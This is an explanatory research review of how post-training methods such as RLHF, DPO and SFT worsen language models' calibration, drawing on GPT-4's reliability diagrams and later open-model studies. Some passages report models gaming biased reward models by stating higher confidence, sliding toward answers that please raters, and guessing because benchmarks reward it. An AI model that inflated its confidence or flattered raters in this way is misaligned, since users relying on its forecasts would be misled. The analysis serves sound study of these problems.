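Slightly biased raters can produce a shift of 2 if β is small. At β = 0.1, they need to choose the pleasing answer only 55% of the time, compared with 88% at β = 1.

The two columns are similar for high forecasts, so a test that used only statements to which the old model gave a high probability would find overconfidence in both cases and might not distinguish them. The columns differ most for low forecasts, where sharpening lowers the probability and the shift raises it.

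No single temperature can undo the shift. Raising the temperature moves a forecast toward 0.50 but never past it, so it can't bring 0.76 back to 0.30. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds would work, but only for statements where "yes" is the pleasing answer. For a statement that the agency will reject the drug, "no" is the pleasing answer, so the correction has to go the other way. For many statements, neither answer is more pleasing, and no correction is needed.

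Because of this shift, a correction based on the forecast alone may restore calibration without recovering what the tuning removed. Suppose "yes" is the pleasing answer for half of a predictor's statements, which come true 30% of the time, while the other half are neutral and come true 76% of the time. A model that gives each group its true rate is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.196. After the shift, the model gives 0.76 to every statement and its score worsens to 0.302. The correction must then give both groups the same number. The best choice is 0.53, which makes the model calibrated again but leaves its score at 0.249, because it can no longer separate the two groups.

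A reward model can score a reply higher simply because it states high confidence. Leng and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 and attached a random rating to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They then compared copies of the same reply that differed only in this rating. Both models in their main test, a conventional reward model and a DPO model used as one, consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one, even when the reply was the worse one in its pair. When the worse reply carried the high rating and the better reply the low one, the models scored the worse reply above the better one much more often than they had without ratings.

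Datasets for training reward models rarely contain numerical confidence ratings, so raters probably did not teach the preference for high stated confidence directly. The reward models may have learned to reward confident wording and extended that to numbers. Whatever the cause, a language model trained against such a reward can raise its score by stating higher confidence without being right more often.

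Evidence is mixed on whether RLHF makes stated confidence less calibrated. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama3-8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence rating, so the uncorrected reward model scored the ratings too. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence when the models answered without reasoning first.

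| Dataset | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 |

In this table, ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on four of the six datasets, although Leng and colleagues summarise their results by saying that it degraded calibration. The reason seems to be that accuracy rose more than confidence did. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy went from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 92.6% before PPO and 93.7% after.

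The last column is a better test of the mechanism because there the biased reward acted on the ratings themselves. ECE was higher than after SFT on five of the six datasets. The ratings also became less informative. On SciQ, the probability that a correct answer had a higher rating than an incorrect one was 0.65 after ordinary PPO but 0.50, which is chance level, when training included the confidence prompts. The experiment measured stated confidences, so it doesn't show that the token probabilities moved in the same way.

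### Why DPO keeps widening the margin

If the rewards are finite, the KL-penalised optimum shifts the log-odds by a finite amount. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, but no finite shift minimises its usual loss for a single preference pair.

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, define the margin as

Δ = log(q_w/p_w) − log(q_l/p_l),

which measures how much the new model has raised w relative to l since training began. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Its slope with respect to the margin is

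−β · σ(−βΔ).

Since σ is always positive, the slope is negative at every finite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. The slope flattens as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, it is −0.05 when the margin is 0, −0.027 when it is 10 and −0.0007 when it is 50.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) base a theorem on this slope. They consider two answers about a fact the reference model doesn't know, so it assigns them roughly the same small probability. The two reference terms then cancel, leaving a margin of log(q_w/q_l). Gradient descent keeps increasing this margin, and they conclude that the model's first token approaches certainty even though the model has learned nothing about the fact.

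The slope is negative for any pair, even without these assumptions. The assumptions matter for inferring a confident answer from a growing margin, and that inference is less secure. The margin is a ratio of two answers' probabilities, so it can grow while both answers become less likely and a third becomes more likely. The same weights affect many pairs, which may prevent the model from widening every margin. The theorem covers only the pairs used in training, so experiments are needed to determine whether the overconfidence spreads to other questions.

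Giving each pair a single, fixed label also removes the stopping point that disagreement between raters would provide. If a share s of raters prefer w and the rest prefer l, the slope becomes β·(σ(βΔ) − s). This is zero when βΔ equals the log-odds of s, which is the same finite shift that RLHF would produce. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can still balance each other while the model treats those pairs alike, but after several passes through the data it may begin to memorise individual pairs and lose that balance. SFT has a similar stopping point when its examples vary, at the frequencies in those examples.

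Stopping training early limits the damage because the margin takes time to grow. Huang and colleagues ran DPO for ten epochs on an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. They measured the gap between the scores of the two most likely first tokens, which equals the log-odds between them.

| After DPO epoch | Average first-token gap | ECE | Accuracy | Wrong answers with confidence of 95% or more |
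|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 0.282 | 47.6% | 1,630 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 0.324 | 46.8% | 1,890 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 0.354 | 45.8% | 2,045 |
| 8 | 4.38 | 0.391 | 43.8% | 2,409 |
| 10 | 4.51 | 0.410 | 42.9% | 2,137 |

The gap and the ECE rose throughout, although the number of confident errors fell after the eighth epoch. The size of the increase is uncertain because other tables in the paper give a gap of about 3.9 and an ECE of about 0.38 after one epoch of what appears to be the same training, which would make the later rise in ECE much smaller. Ten epochs is far more than developers normally use, and the paper presents the run as a stress test for its margin-capping method.

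A higher β, which ties the model more closely to the reference model, also helps. The first-token gap was 3.61 before DPO. After one epoch, it was 4.07 with β at 0.05, 3.90 at 0.10 and 3.79 at 0.20. ECE also fell as β rose, from 0.389 to 0.370. At the optimum, halving β would double the shift. Here it made the change in the gap only about 1.6 times as large, presumably because one epoch is too short to reach the optimum.

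Huang and colleagues also tried SimPO, a preference method with no reference model. It sets a target for the margin but keeps pushing the margin up after reaching it. SimPO produced a slightly higher ECE than DPO (0.390 against 0.378) and lower accuracy (45.4% against 47.1%), though its first-token gap was smaller. Removing the reference model therefore did some harm, but growing margins alone don't seem to explain the results.

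The pressure to widen the margin does not always have a visible effect. In Qwen3-8B, whose first-token probabilities were initially more spread out, the gap stayed at about 2.2 under DPO.

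## The GPT-4 result and what it shows

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). One shows the GPT-4 base model and the other the post-trained model, both on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering 57 subjects. For each model, OpenAI sorted the token probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C and D) on every question into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct.

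The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, but the post-trained model's do not. OpenAI writes in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Neither the caption nor the text states an expected calibration error, but the values people usually quote from the graphs are 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

An ECE of 0.074 may sound modest, but the graphs include all four options, which keeps the number small. Suppose a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 1 and the other letters 0, and its choice is right on a fraction a of the questions. The chosen letters make up a quarter of the options and have a gap of 1 − a. The remaining three quarters have a gap of (1 − a)/3, because one of the three rejected letters is correct whenever the choice is wrong. If the ECE covers every plotted option, then

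ECE = ¼ × (1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2.

The GPT-4 base model answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly. A model with that accuracy that was always completely certain would have an ECE of 0.068, slightly below the post-trained model's 0.074. This comparison is rough because accuracy on OpenAI's subset may have been different, but it suggests that the post-trained model was about as badly calibrated as a completely certain one. Many other studies calculate ECE from only the chosen answers, which would double the completely certain model's ECE, so their figures aren't directly comparable with 0.074.

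### What OpenAI changed and what it left out

OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. It also didn't identify the subset of MMLU. Post-training included RLHF, additional SFT examples and rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that grade replies against a written rubric, for example rewarding a refusal to explain how to make a bomb. The graphs compare the model only before and after post-training as a whole, so they can't show which part worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B after SFT and again after DPO, so their comparison is more informative on that point.

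In an appendix, OpenAI compared the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. These averages don't establish that post-training damaged only GPT-4's confidence and left its knowledge alone, because the exams and the calibration graphs used different methods. The models wrote an explanation before choosing each exam answer, whereas the calibration graphs use the probabilities of the answer letters. Scores on some individual exams also changed a lot. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The microeconomics test had only 30 questions, so the fall is a difference of four questions and could easily be noise.

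Other results suggest that post-training did change some of GPT-4's answers. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested the base and released models on medical questions without letting them reason first. They report that the base model generally scored 3–5% higher. On practice questions for Step 2 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the base model scored 90.6% and the released model 84.8% when the prompt contained no worked examples. With five examples, the difference shrank to two points. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, which the researchers adapted slightly to a chat format for the released model.

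By contrast, OpenAI reports a large improvement in accuracy after RLHF on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, though it did not check whether the RLHF data contained any of the test questions. The improvement is plausible because a base model learns how often people repeat a misconception, and raters can teach it that the misconception is wrong.

Sharpening can't produce these changes in accuracy, because it never changes which option is most likely. If the most likely option changed on some questions, post-training must have done something besides sharpening, and restoring the old temperature would not recover the old probabilities on those questions.

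### A model that one temperature largely repaired

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had seen the same kind of damage a year earlier and found it easier to repair. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), mainly covers base models with up to 52 billion weights. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters, and including examples in the prompt improved calibration. But the results depended heavily on the format, and both accuracy and calibration worsened when "none of the above" replaced the last option, even in the largest model. MMLU's lettered options are therefore a favourable test for a base model, and the 0.007 for GPT-4 may not carry over to other kinds of question.

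Kadavath and colleagues gave their 52-billion-weight model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. This test is closer to the intended use of a predictor that judges single statements. The model was well calibrated over most of the probability range but overconfident near 0 and 1.

They then ran what they call a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Calibration looked very poor, but dividing the log-probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it, and the same temperature worked on three different evaluations. With two options, this correction would turn a forecast of 0.89 back into 0.70. The result fits the sharpening that the simple model of RLHF predicts. An earlier evaluation of gender bias had also suggested sharpening, since RLHF models scored about the same as a base model at a lower temperature.

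The researchers saw this as reason to hope that calibration can survive some kinds of fine-tuning, but warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort it in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct. A 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues treats this concern more formally, separating "calibratable" from "non-calibratable" regimes with bounds on ECE and a threshold for accuracy.

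OpenAI published no temperature-adjusted graph, so we don't know how much of GPT-4's miscalibration a temperature adjustment would have fixed. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidences GPT-4 stated in words or digits were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, even after temperature scaling. This hints that a single temperature may not remove nearly all of the damage, but the study used different questions, and stated confidences may have been better calibrated for other reasons.

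Exam questions may also make the repair look easier than it would be for a forecaster. Raters might well want to hear that a migraine drug will be approved, and no single temperature can undo the resulting shift in its forecasts. MMLU would mostly fail to detect such a shift, because raters have no particular reason to want the answer to a chemistry question to be C.

### Does the number still express a belief?

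OpenAI's GPT-4 graphs use token probabilities, and the model did not have to describe its confidence. The graphs confused a lot of people. Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting global catastrophes, thought at first glance that post-training had made GPT-4 a far worse forecaster. Some readers concluded that RLHF had taught the model to exaggerate its stated confidence to win over its raters, but OpenAI didn't measure stated confidence.

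Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose 2017 paper OpenAI cites for RLHF, offered a more innocent explanation. Suppose what a model has learned supports an 80% chance that the answer is A and a 20% chance that it is B. A base model predicts what text comes next, so with a suitable prompt it gives A a probability of about 0.8. RLHF trains the model to choose the reply that people will rate most highly. A helpful person would say A every time, or perhaps "probably A", rather than say B one time in five. A model that does the same will give A a probability near 1, so its reliability diagram will show poor calibration even though its answers have not misled anyone about what it has learned.

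We can check this with a little algebra. Suppose that raters give a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect answer 0. If the model says A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

If A is correct 80% of the time, a model that answers A 80% of the time gets an average reward of 0.68, while one that always answers A gets 0.80. This is the improper linear score again, so rewarding correct answers is not enough to keep the probability calibrated. The reward has to score the probability itself with a proper scoring rule such as log loss. A KL penalty keeps q, the probability of answering A, below 1 but doesn't hold it at 0.8.

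Christiano's critics mostly accepted this account of the incentives. One of them replied that token probabilities trained directly for accuracy would still be valuable. If RLHF amounted to a proper scoring rule on factual questions, the probability of saying "yes" would equal the probability that "yes" is true, and nobody would need another way to extract the latter. Christiano agreed that RLHF probably doesn't amount to one, even when a user asks the model to quantify its uncertainty, because learned reward models handle quantitative trade-offs poorly. He also expected the tuned model's explicit estimates to be worse than the base model's probabilities, at least if the tuned model didn't reason first.

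Christiano's reading is reassuring for a chat assistant, because users see the answer but not the token probability, and it hardly matters if that probability now means "how likely I am to say this". When the token probability is the product, the same reading describes a complete failure. The user wants to know whether drug X has a 70% or a 95% chance of approval, and a model that always gives the likelier answer assigns a probability close to 100% in either case. The predictor only has to judge whether a statement will turn out true or false, and Laird points out that for this task calibration means the same thing for a language model as for a human forecaster.

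A more pessimistic commenter suggested that RLHF corrupts what the model has learned, as well as changing how it picks an answer. Large-scale corruption should have made GPT-4 much less accurate, but its average exam score stayed flat. Some corruption is still possible, since scores fell on medical questions. This would be worse for a predictor than a change in how it picks answers, because no adjustment to the output could restore knowledge the network had lost.

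### The uneven distortion

Another objection to Christiano's account was based on the second graph, where the post-trained model was much better calibrated in the bins from 10% to 40% than in those from 60% to 90%. The objection was that if the model had simply learned to give its best answer, that wouldn't obviously explain such uneven damage.

Sharpening on four-option questions could explain a good part of this. With two options, sharpening is symmetric around 0.5, so a forecast of 0.3 is off by as much as a forecast of 0.7. With four equally likely options, each has a probability of 0.25, which sharpening leaves unchanged. The table lists a tuned model's sharpened probabilities and their values before tuning, calculated with Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5. If the original model was calibrated, the earlier probabilities are also the observed frequencies.

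| Probability after sharpening | Before, if the other three options are equally likely | Before, if there is only one serious rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

At 0.80, the sharpened model is overconfident in both columns, by 16 to 33 percentage points. At 0.30, it is slightly overconfident in one column and underconfident in the other, so the errors partly cancel when a bin contains both kinds of question. A reliability diagram would show small gaps in the lower bins and large gaps in the higher ones, much as the commenter described.

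So the unevenness does not refute Christiano's reading, provided we take it as describing a tendency. A model that always gave its best answer with complete certainty would have no points in the middle of the graph. GPT-4 had some, which is what we would expect if training stopped short of certainty or a KL penalty limited the sharpening. Moderate sharpening can also be repaired, because it compresses the difference between a 70% and a 95% chance and adjusting the temperature can expand it again. Temperature can't recover that difference once the model is completely certain in both cases.

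The dispute also matters for where a developer could safely apply approval tuning. Christiano argues that the model becomes certain because people reward the answer itself. A developer who rewarded only the wording of explanations would remove that incentive. The forecast might still move, because the explanation layer and the predictor share weights, but we can't tell by how much from his argument or OpenAI's graphs. GPT-4's raters judged whole replies, which would often have included an answer to a question. The graphs therefore show how GPT-4's answer probabilities changed after post-training, but they are weaker evidence of a leak in the strict sense, where approval tuning aimed at one output alters another.

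### A better result on medical questions

Within days of GPT-4's release, Nori and colleagues reported measurements that seemed to show the opposite. They measured calibration on official practice questions for the medical licensing exam, using the probability each model gave to the answer it selected. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

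This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's graphs, since the researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and didn't plot a calibration curve for the base model. GPT-4 could be far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 and still worse than it was before post-training. Accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be. The released GPT-4 scored about 84% on these exams without worked examples, so even complete certainty would have overstated its accuracy by only about 16 points on average. GPT-3.5 scored 49% on the larger of the two sets, so it could have overstated its accuracy by as much as 51 points. Some of GPT-4's advantage must come from being right more often.

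A probability of 0.96 implies one mistake in 25 answers, but GPT-4's 93% accuracy means it made about one in 14. That difference would matter to a user relying on a predictor for high-stakes decisions.

*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports how often two later OpenAI models gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on MMLU. GPT-4o did so on 22.7% of questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. The paper's recalibration method still reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MMLU to 4.8%. But any correction that uses only the raw confidence must give every answer at 1.0 the same revised value, so it can't show which of those answers are more likely to be correct. Without results for the base models, we can't say how much of this certainty came from approval tuning.

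GPT-4's graphs are now a historical result about one model whose training OpenAI did not describe. Open models are better for studying the effect because researchers can test the same model after each stage of training, using several temperatures and prompts. Most of the useful evidence since 2023 comes from such experiments.

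## Measurements on other models since GPT-4

In every pair of open models described below, the post-trained version had less calibrated token probabilities than the base version. But the size of the effect varies a lot, and the studies disagree about which stage of training causes it. Hardly any of them concern forecasts of real events.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

*The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026) reports some of the largest effects. Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained versions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and the rest from TriviaQA. A program marked a reply correct if it contained any recorded name for the right answer. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. They counted wrong replies with a confidence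 of 0.95 or more as confident errors.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Confident errors | Share of confident replies that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
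| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, partly because the models gave more confident replies overall. Mistral-Nemo gave about three times as many, and the share of them that were wrong also roughly tripled, which together account for its tenfold increase. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is therefore a better guide to calibration. At most 5% of the replies a calibrated model gives with 95% confidence or more should be wrong. All five base models met this standard, and none of the post-trained models did.

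Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed that 493 were real falsehoods rather than marking mistakes. Repeated sampling did little to reveal the model's uncertainty. When the researchers drew ten more replies at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of the confident errors came back with the same false name. In base models, the amount that sampled replies varied in meaning separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a score of 0.78 where 0.5 is chance, but in post-trained models the score was 0.51.

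The size of the rise in ECE is less certain than its direction. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in these results. A ten-point drop in accuracy with no drop in confidence can alone raise a model's ECE by about 0.10, which is less than half of Mistral-Nemo's rise from 0.017 to 0.264. It also isn't clear that accuracy fell. In a separate breakdown by dataset, Huang and colleagues report that post-training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on PopQA from 28.5% to 38.2%, and the counts of confident errors also differ from those in the main results. ECE rose severalfold in both sets of figures.

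A reply's average token probability can also be much higher than the probability that its answer is right, because most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict. Suppose a model gives each of two film directors a probability of 0.5. If the name takes one token and the other 13 tokens in the sentence are nearly certain, the reply's average is 0.95 and it counts as confident. In a three-token reply, the average would be only 0.79. A model that writes longer replies after post-training can therefore look more certain of its answer than it is.

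### Single-letter answers and larger models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, avoided both difficulties by using MMLU, where each answer is a single letter. Accuracy rose after post-training in all six pairs they tested. Their models had up to 70 billion weights, while Huang and colleagues stopped at about 14 billion. The table gives ECE for the base model, for the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and for the post-trained model in its usual chat format.

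| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Share of answers wrong in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

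The last column gives the ECE of a completely certain model with the same accuracy, calculated on the chosen answers only. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, as OpenAI did, but a completely certain Gemma 3 4B would then have an ECE of only 0.21. Their figures fit a calculation on chosen answers much better, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.074.

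In each family, the larger model had the lower ECE after post-training, but a more accurate model also has less room to be overconfident. To account for this, we can divide each model's ECE by the ECE it would have if it were always completely certain. The ratio is then similar for the two sizes in each family. It is a little over half for both Llama models, between 80% and 90% for both Qwen models, and close to 100% for both Gemma models. How a developer trains its models seems to affect calibration more here than their size does.

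*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in three pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using three multiple-choice tests. The ECE of the token probabilities rose in all nine combinations of pair and test. The smallest rise was from 8.0% to 8.5%, for Llama 3.1 on the grade-school science questions of ARC-Easy, and the largest was from 1.2% to 22.3%, for Mistral on MMLU.

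The ECE of stated confidence, however, fell in six of the nine cases. Llama's results suggest this was because post-training raised confidence overall, which helped on easier tests. Its average stated confidence rose from just under 50% to just over 90% on both ARC-Easy and MMLU. Llama answered 82% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, so the higher figure was closer to its accuracy and ECE fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. On MMLU it answered only 68% correctly, and ECE rose from 16.6% to 23.7%.

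Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the percentages that models stated became less calibrated in all six of their pairs. But they asked each model about all four options in turn, so a model that was confident in every option would have been wrong three times out of four. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen.

### Weights or chat format

Post-trained models usually receive questions through a chat template, a fixed format that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Base models receive plain text. If the template itself makes a model overconfident, comparing the two versions in their usual formats overstates how much the weight changes from training increased overconfidence.

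On MMLU, post-training raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points when both versions received the same plain prompt, and the template added only another 2.7. Huang and colleagues ran a similar control on their factual questions and found that the format had a larger effect there. The table gives the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt | Increase over base with plain prompt |
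|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7× |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0× |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1× |

The paper concludes that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but its counts don't support this. Dropping the chat format removed about half of the added errors for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The paper's main text also describes the prompts as identical, but the plain prompt lacked the instruction and the two worked examples that the base model received. Still, the weights very probably did change in a way that makes these models overconfident. Two missing examples are unlikely to explain an increase of 4 to 14 times, and the MMLU results also suggest a change in the weights.

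Part of the chat template's effect seems to depend on whether an answer appears as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as the user's suggestion, and asked whether the answers were correct. The models' confidence, measured by the probability of the token "true", was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. A predictor might escape this bias if a separate query-interpretation step supplied the statements it assesses, because they would not appear as its own earlier replies. Its developers could also leave chat markers out of its prompts, but neither measure would undo the change that tuning made to the weights.

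### Which stage does the damage

Huang and colleagues tested four versions of the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model, published after successive stages of its training, on the same questions. Replies averaged about three tokens at every stage, so their average token probabilities are comparable. The table also gives the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability and is zero when the model is certain.

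| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident replies that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1) | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

DPO added 363 confident errors, more than any other stage but less than half of the total increase. SFT added 195 and the final stage added 231. SFT had the largest proportional effect because it quadrupled a small number. Treating the whole difference between the base and finished models as the effect of approval tuning would overstate that effect by a factor of about two.

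Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, made 186 confident errors before SFT, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 doesn't show that SFT fixed the problem, because SFT also lengthened replies from about 3 tokens to about 11, and the wording of a full sentence varies enough to pull the average token probability below 0.95. With a threshold of 0.80, confident errors rose slightly after SFT, from 1,341 to 1,473. After DPO, replies ran to 30 or 40 tokens, so these counts are weak evidence about the effect of either stage. First-token entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO, but the first token of a full sentence may be "The", which reveals nothing about the answer. The comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues is more reliable here because they grouped replies by meaning. They found most of the damage to a Mistral-7B lineage after SFT.

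Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, with three epochs of SFT and then three of RLHF. They measured ECE on predicting the next token of ordinary text, naming people and things in Wikipedia sentences, and answering MMLU questions. SFT generally worsened calibration, more so with each epoch, but RLHF made no significant difference.

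Much of this is probably because they trained only a low-rank adapter during RLHF, which limits how much the model can change. Their SFT experiments suggest that this limit matters, since full training made calibration visibly worse over successive epochs, while training an adapter often changed ECE by only about 0.001. Comparing full SFT with adapter-based RLHF therefore can't show that preference training is harmless when all the weights can change.

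RLHF also started from a model whose calibration SFT had already damaged. The SFT data was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 rather repetitive instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, and it harmed calibration more than any other data the researchers tried. Conversations written by volunteers did less harm, and after one epoch they even improved calibration on MMLU. If Alpaca had already made the model much too confident, further sharpening would have had less room to raise ECE. The preferences came from GPT-4, which had ranked replies to the same Alpaca instructions, so training on them may have taught the model little that was new. Finally, Zhu and colleagues used PPO, while Tülu and Zephyr used DPO, whose usual loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers in a pair widens.

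SFT harmed calibration in both Zhu's experiments and the Tülu sequence, so the disagreement is mainly about what preference training adds. But SFT doesn't always harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* reports further training of Qwen3-4B on seven kinds of task, with the same data used for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while the other two methods made confidence less reliable. The SFT examples were correct answers to the kinds of question used in the test, so the model learned the right frequencies. Alpaca's examples had no such connection with MMLU. DPO did harm even though its pairs concerned correctness, which suggests that part of the harm comes from the DPO objective and would arise whatever the raters preferred.

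### Guessing and checkable answers

Kalai and colleagues point to benchmark scoring as a source of overconfidence that doesn't involve human approval. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so a model scores better by guessing than by abstaining, however unsure it is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at best. A developer who picks training methods by their benchmark scores will therefore favour methods that train models to guess.

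Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

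This argument is a better explanation of why models rarely admit ignorance than of why their token probabilities are too high. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. None of the replies expressed doubt, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was uncertain. A model can guess in this way and still be well calibrated if we measure its confidence by repeated sampling.

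Developers put more direct pressure on token probabilities when they use right-or-wrong marks as a training reward. This reward is the linear score again, which is highest on average when the model always gives its most likely answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that ordinary reinforcement learning with such rewards harms calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) find the same in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* and argue that the gradient for raising accuracy conflicts with the gradient for reducing calibration error.

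The last stage of Tülu's training used rewards of this kind, and confident errors rose from 621 to 852. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) makes that result look less general. It compared models from two open families, Tülu and OLMo, before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning, using questions that both versions answered correctly. No comparison showed a significant change in confidence after correction for multiple tests. Both findings can be true, because a study of correct answers can't detect growing confidence in wrong ones. The final stage often made the smaller models easier to mislead. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, the effect of a misleading cue in the prompt grew by 0.075 on one set of questions, while the 70-billion-parameter version showed no such change.

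Reinforcement learning can also change when a model's confidence is informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics problems by several methods. They tested whether the model's certainty about its first token, before any reasoning, predicted which problems it would solve. The original model scored 0.594 on average, slightly better than chance. After reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the score was 0.320, which means the model tended to be more certain about the problems it would fail. Its confidence was useful again after it had finished reasoning, when a vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. Li and colleagues measured how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, which is different from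 ECE, but a predictor that gives its probability before reasoning could have the same problem.

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration, depending on what it rewards. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models rewarded with the log score, the Brier score or another proper score all ended with a lower ECE than the model they started from, on 965 forecasting questions kept out of training. A developer who finds that a model has lost its calibration therefore needs to know what each training stage rewarded, not just which method it used.

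### Overconfidence in the late layers

If post-training changes the weights, we can also ask where in the network the overconfidence appears. These language models compute each token's probability in a series of layers. The logit lens takes the network's internal state after an earlier layer and applies the final step that normally turns the last layer's state into probabilities. This roughly shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that earlier layer.

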